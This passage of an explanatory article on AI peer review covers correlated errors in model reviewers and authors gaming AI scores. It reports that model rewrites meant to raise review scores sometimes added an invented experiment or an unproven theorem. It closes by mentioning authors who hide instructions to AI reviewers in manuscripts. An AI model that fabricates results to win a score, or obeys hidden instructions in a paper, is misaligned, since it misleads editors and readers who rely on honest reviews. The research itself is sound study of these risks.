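Authors could judge the reviews instead of editors or AI, because they know their paper in detail and have to use the reviews, but their verdicts also conflict. Li reports that in a 2026 study by Lemberger and colleagues in *EMBO Reports*, a biology journal, authors rated the human reviews better on everything except clarity and politeness. In the AAAI-26 survey, authors preferred the AI reviews on most criteria.

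Some of this difference could come from the human reviewers. A biology journal's editors choose two or three specialists for each paper, whereas AAAI had to find reviewers for almost 23,000 papers at once. The AAAI authors also did not have to answer the AI reviews point by point, as Li notes, so they could use the helpful comments and ignore the rest.

Authors are not neutral judges either. Li concedes that they may prefer the review that asks for less work, which would favour a human report with five comments over an AI report with 30. Authors also tend to give higher ratings to reviews that recommend acceptance. An editor has neither motive but knows the paper less well.

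Zancanaro and colleagues propose judging a review by whether it agrees with the editor's final decision, which they argue is what ultimately matters, rather than by people's opinions of the review. This test favors human reviewers, because the editor normally reads their reports before deciding. Suppose a human reviewer wrongly claims that a trial had no control group, and the editor believes it and rejects the paper. The mistaken review then agrees with the decision, while an AI review that describes the trial correctly and recommends acceptance does not.

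Having specialists read the paper and judge each criticism separately, as Kim and colleagues did, avoids most of these problems. Applied to the Harvard reviews, this method could show whether Claude found the points that the paid experts considered most important. This matters because a reader may prefer a review with 15 good comments even if it lacks the one that would have changed the paper. Claude may have missed some of these points, since a study by Klotzbücher and colleagues, which also used paid experts in economics and social science, found that GPT-5 Pro was inconsistent at identifying the concerns the experts had raised.

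Only an experiment with real revisions can show which kind of review does more good. Li's search found about 20 papers on AI reviews, none of which had tested their effect in a realistic review cycle. A service could randomly assign authors to receive either a human or an AI review, then collect their revised papers. Specialists who did not know which kind of review each author had received would compare each draft with its revision, and the authors would record how many hours the changes took. rapidPeer already sends authors reviews before they submit their papers, so it could run this experiment without putting any publication decision at risk.

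## Similar reviews, shared errors and scores raised by rewriting

An AI review can be better than a human one and still add little to a committee. Editors ask several people to read a paper because each may notice something the others miss, and because errors in their scores partly cancel in the average. Both benefits shrink if the reviewers notice the same things and make the same errors. Baumann and colleagues argue that language models produce similar reviews, and that authors can exploit this by rewriting their papers to get higher scores from them.

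Their evidence on similarity comes from two sets of reviews. The larger set has 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. A detector from Pangram Labs labelled 15,899 of these reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated. To check the detector, the researchers searched submitting authors' public comments for complaints that a reviewer had used AI. They found 58 complaints, and the detector had flagged 50 of the reviews in question. For the other set, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote new reviews of 60 of the papers, all with the same prompt.

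### Similar words or similar criticisms?

To compare two reviews, Baumann and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar language and subject matter get similar lists. The similarity of two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. For each paper, the researchers averaged this number over all pairs of reviews. They also compared reviews of different papers.

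| Average similarity | Human reviews | New AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper, whole review | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Same paper, weaknesses and questions only | 0.658 | 0.835 |
| Different papers, whole review | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude) |

Any two reviews of the same paper share its subject and technical terms, so even the human figure in the top row is high. Without the summaries and lists of strengths, the human reviews were much less alike, while the AI reviews were only slightly less alike. The AI reviews were therefore similar in the parts where a reviewer criticises the paper.

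The models also reused stock questions. The words "how does the method handle" appear in Claude's reviews of 13 of the 60 papers, and "if not, can you comment on" in GPT-5.1's reviews of 8. Using the same prompt for every review probably encouraged this. In a sample of 2,000 AI-generated reviews that ICLR received, the most common phrase appeared in 0.8%, compared with 0.5% for the other reviews. Real reviewers use different models and prompts, and some edit the output.

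The similarity between reviews of different papers is also less striking at the real conference, at 0.486 for AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest. If the similarities follow normal distributions, a random pair of AI-generated reviews is more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time, or 54% among reviews of comparable length. The true difference may be larger, because people wrote some of the other reviews with AI help.

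However, an embedding mixes what a review criticises with how it is worded. Suppose three people review the invented paper about faster text generation. One writes, "The speed-up in the abstract does not match the table." Another writes, "The p-value in the abstract does not match the table", which is almost identical but concerns a different fault. The third writes, "The authors overstate their gain by about 11%", which is the first objection in other words (2.5 is 11% more than 2.25). An embedding would probably rate the first two sentences as the most alike. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't directly capture differences in argument. Since models tend to share a style, the measure may exaggerate how much their criticisms agree.

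Gusev avoids most of this problem by counting the criticisms that two reviews share. To test whether a common style makes criticisms look shared, Gusev had a language model rewrite human reviews from before 2023 while keeping their points. This raised the overlap by at most 0.9 percentage points. In 2024–2025, pairs of ICLR reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped 3.0 points more than unflagged pairs on the same papers. The gap was 4.5 points in 2026–2027. Most of the convergence therefore seems to be in content rather than style.

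So far, the harm to authors is modest. In 2026, a third ICLR review raised an average of 6.12 problems that the other two didn't, and in 2027 it raised 5.46. The overlap is much larger when models write the reviews alone. Kim and colleagues found 21% overlap between models and 3% between humans, but replacing one human reviewer with one AI reviewer barely made a panel less diverse.

How much reviews vary also depends on the system's design. *ScholarPeer* (2026) uses a different measure of diversity, on which human committees scored 0.43. Its own system, in which several AI agents search the literature and question the manuscript, scored 0.31. Models with extra training for reviewing scored only 0.01 to 0.02, so their repeated reviews of a paper were nearly interchangeable.

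Reviews can be similar because they are all correct, as when every reviewer points out that the speed-up is 2.25. The harm from similar reviews depends on what they all miss and whether their scores err in the same direction.

### Do AI scores predict acceptance less well?

In the sample of 60 papers, the scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude correlated at 0.49, while those of two human reviewers correlated at 0.14. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports a similar average correlation, 0.48, among GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 at a conference that used AI systems as both authors and reviewers. Baumann and colleagues adapted their prompt from that conference, so the two results are not entirely independent.

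The results suggest that the two models agree partly because they share preferences that people don't have, though 60 papers are too few to be confident. If the models agreed only because they judged the same quality as human reviewers with less noise, each model's correlation with a single human should be around √(0.49 × 0.14), or 0.26. GPT-5.1 reached 0.26, but Claude reached only 0.12.

Baumann and colleagues examined real ICLR reviews. On 8,015 papers with at least one AI-generated review and one other review, the average score from the AI-generated reviews predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.710, compared with 0.822 for the average score from the other reviews. They present this gap as a practical disadvantage of relying on reviewers that produce similar reviews.

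As in other studies, the human scores influenced the decisions they were used to predict. This matters less here because the AI-generated reviews were also official reviews that the area chairs read. But some area chairs may have discounted reviews that looked as if a chatbot had written them, and those reviews' scores would then predict decisions less well even if they were sound judgments of the papers. The average score across all reviews predicted decisions best, with an AUC of 0.884, as one would expect if area chairs considered every review.

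The human average also drew on more scores per paper. ICLR papers had about 3.9 reviews each. If the AI-generated reviews were distributed at random, a paper with at least one had about 1.4 of them on average, along with 2.5 human reviews. The human average should therefore predict better even if individual human scores are no better than AI scores.

Baumann and colleagues partly correct for this by looking at the 1,850 papers that had at least two reviews of each kind. On these papers, the AUC was 0.751 for the AI-generated reviews and 0.798 for the others. The gap shrank from 0.112 to 0.047, so the number of reviews probably explains much of the original gap. The remaining difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but area chairs who distrusted AI-generated reviews could have produced it.

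It is also unclear whether a person or a model chose these scores. The detector examined the text of a review, and a reviewer who pasted in a model's comments may still have chosen the rating. So the result is better evidence about reviewers who submit AI-written text than about scores a model gives directly.

### Eight models as a committee

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller and colleagues, December 2026) tests much more directly whether models make the same errors. The researchers gave panels of up to eight models 1,404 submissions from six machine-learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. The models reviewed the submissions, read the authors' replies, held a discussion and made a final decision, and the researchers compared each stage with the human record. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) lists the eight model families as Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok,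 Qwen, GLM and Kimi.

Individual models' scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as closely as the human reviewers agreed with one another, and Kimi K3 did best. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of the humans.

A simple calculation shows why correlated errors are so costly. It is an illustration and not the method that Mueller and colleagues used. Suppose each reviewer's score is the right score plus an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of *r*. The average of *n* scores then has an error variance of

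σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

With independent reviewers, *r* is 0 and the variance is σ²/*n*. A panel of *n* reviewers with correlated errors is therefore worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. For eight reviewers and a correlation of 0.3, this is 8/3.1, or about 2.6.

| Number of reviewers | Worth if *r* = 0 | Worth if *r* = 0.1 | Worth if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
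| 8 | 8 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |

If the correlation between model errors is 0.3, any number of models is equivalent to at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent reviewers. Human errors are correlated too, so models compare slightly better with real reviewers. If the correlation between human errors were 0.1, eight models at 0.3 would be equivalent to about 3.1 people.

The study counts any departure from the human reviewers' judgment as an error. If all eight models noticed a false step in a proof that the human reviewers had missed, and scored the paper lower for it, the study would count this as a shared error. Some of the correlation between the models' errors could therefore come from models correctly noticing the same things.

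The omissions are harder to explain in this way. The eight reviews together still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised. In the study by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5 alone covered about half of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised at ICLR. If eight models each independently found a random half, together they would miss only about 0.4% (0.5⁸). Even allowing for differences between the two studies, the models must overlook many of the same weaknesses.

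Some of those omissions are forgivable because human criticisms can be trivial, mistaken or a matter of taste. Newsroom America also notes that the main measure of omissions gives the models no credit for concerns that only they raised. Mueller and colleagues have released human annotations of the missed weaknesses, so other researchers can check how many mattered.

Contamination probably improved the models' results, since many of the papers are several years old and a model that had memorised a paper's reception would tend to agree more closely with the human reviewers.

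### When the models read one another's reviews

Discussion did not correct the models' shared errors. Newsroom America reports that after the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Human reviewers also converge during discussion, as the ICLR 2025 scores show, but they start with more independent opinions.

In a separate experiment, nine AI systems acted as area chairs. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of the submissions when they received AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they received the original human reviews. For one rejected paper, all nine recommended acceptance after reading the AI reviews, but most recommended rejection after reading the human ones.

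This comparison favours the human reviews because the real area chairs had based their decisions on them. An AI chair that reads the same reviews gets many of the reasons for the decision it has to match. The gap between 11.2% and 5.8% is therefore weak evidence that the human reviews were better. The 11.2% is still a reason for conference organisers not to assume a paper is safe to accept because nine systems from different companies all recommend it, since the same reviews may have misled all nine.

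Using models from different companies does not guarantee independence either. Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Two independent models would do so a third of the time if each question had four options and the wrong ones were equally tempting. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and designs differed. Better models may therefore make each review more accurate without making a second review much more useful.

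Pooling works better for finding errors. Zubeldia and colleagues compared which planted errors six reviewing systems caught in the astrophysics papers. The correlations between systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, so systems with similar detection rates often caught different errors. The systems used different prompts and tools as well as different models, which may have contributed to this variation. In Litvak's test, the models together caught many more planted errors than the best single model.

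These results are consistent with the eight-model panel's weak scores. Only one model needs to notice the wrong speed-up, because anyone can then check it against the table. A score of 6 can't be checked that way, so a panel can improve on it only if its members' errors cancel.

### Six remedies

Mueller and colleagues tried six ways of making the panel more independent, including choosing more diverse models, pointing out weaknesses the models had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

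It is easy to make the reviewers' errors less correlated while making the panel's verdicts worse. In the illustration with eight reviewers, suppose that the errors have a shared part with a variance of 0.3 and an individual part with a variance of 0.7, which gives a correlation of 0.3. Adding random noise with a variance of 1 to every score lowers the correlation to 0.15, so the models look more independent. But the error variance of the panel's average rises from 0.39 to 0.51, which makes its verdicts less accurate. Telling the models to disagree can have the same effect if they have no new reason to do so.

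Telling models what they tend to overlook may fail for a related reason. A reminder about novelty may lead a model to comment on it more often without giving it the knowledge to direct those comments at the right papers, as with the model that Shin and colleagues trained.

An independent opinion usually needs different information, such as an earlier paper that the other reviewers haven't read or experience of running the same kind of experiment. A human specialist can supply this, and a model with a search tool might supply some of it. Mueller and colleagues consider AI reviews useful for raising concerns, but they warn against letting a panel of models score papers with no human involved.

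### Raising the score without new experiments

Shared preferences also make it easier to game the scores. An author who learns what one human reviewer likes gains little, because the next paper will probably go to somebody else. If all AI reviewers have similar preferences, the same changes may raise the scores from all of them.

Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite 60 ICLR 2026 papers to obtain higher scores. The model received each paper and an AI review of it, but nobody ran new experiments. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on the ten-point scale across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewing model.

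Random variation between runs can't easily explain an average gain, because the researchers chose the papers at random and such variation should lower about as many scores as it raises. All three reviewing models raised more scores than they lowered. The GPT models tended to raise scores more than Claude did, perhaps because GPT models had done the rewriting. GPT-5.4's rewrites were better at raising scores than GPT-5.1's, so the problem may grow as models improve.

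A gain of 0.45 points would matter most to papers near the cut-off. In the simulated ICLR 2027 conference, drops of 0.1 to 0.5 points were enough for some papers to lose their place. Authors would therefore have an incentive to rewrite, and if many did so, their papers would become more alike. The average similarity between the openings (abstract and introduction) of two papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529 after rewriting.

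Some of the gain in scores may be deserved. The reviewing prompt covers clarity, and a paper that explains its symbols and states its main result early is better, and easier to check, than a confusing paper with the same results. Human reviewers also often ask for clarification. One rewrite added a section on social impact to a paper about hard-to-detect deepfakes, an addition Baumann and colleagues thought was reasonable.

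Other changes did not merit higher scores. The rewrites added 45% more emphatic words, such as "strong" and "robust", than they removed, and 78% more hedges, such as "may" and "suggests". The researchers also read five rewritten papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained an invented experiment with accuracy figures, and another had gained a theorem that the original did not prove. A reviewer can notice a missing proof more easily than plausible invented figures. The researchers selected these five papers for their large gains, so such inventions may be rarer in the rest.

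The study can't show how much of the 0.45 points came from clearer writing, a more confident tone or invented content. To separate these effects, researchers could prohibit new claims in the rewrite and have specialists compare the two versions without knowing which is which. The specialists would need to mark clarity and soundness separately, because a better explanation could deserve a higher mark for clarity, but the mark for soundness should rise only if the original had left out or obscured something the reviewer needed. An overall score from human readers would be less informative, because style influences people too, as it did when they rated padded reviews higher.

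Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 review their own manuscript and printed the review unedited in an appendix. The review contains much the same objection, that no experts compared the original and rewritten papers blind. It also suggests that some of the added text may have been a real improvement.

Some authors have gone further and hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, which most conferences forbid and punish with rejection.
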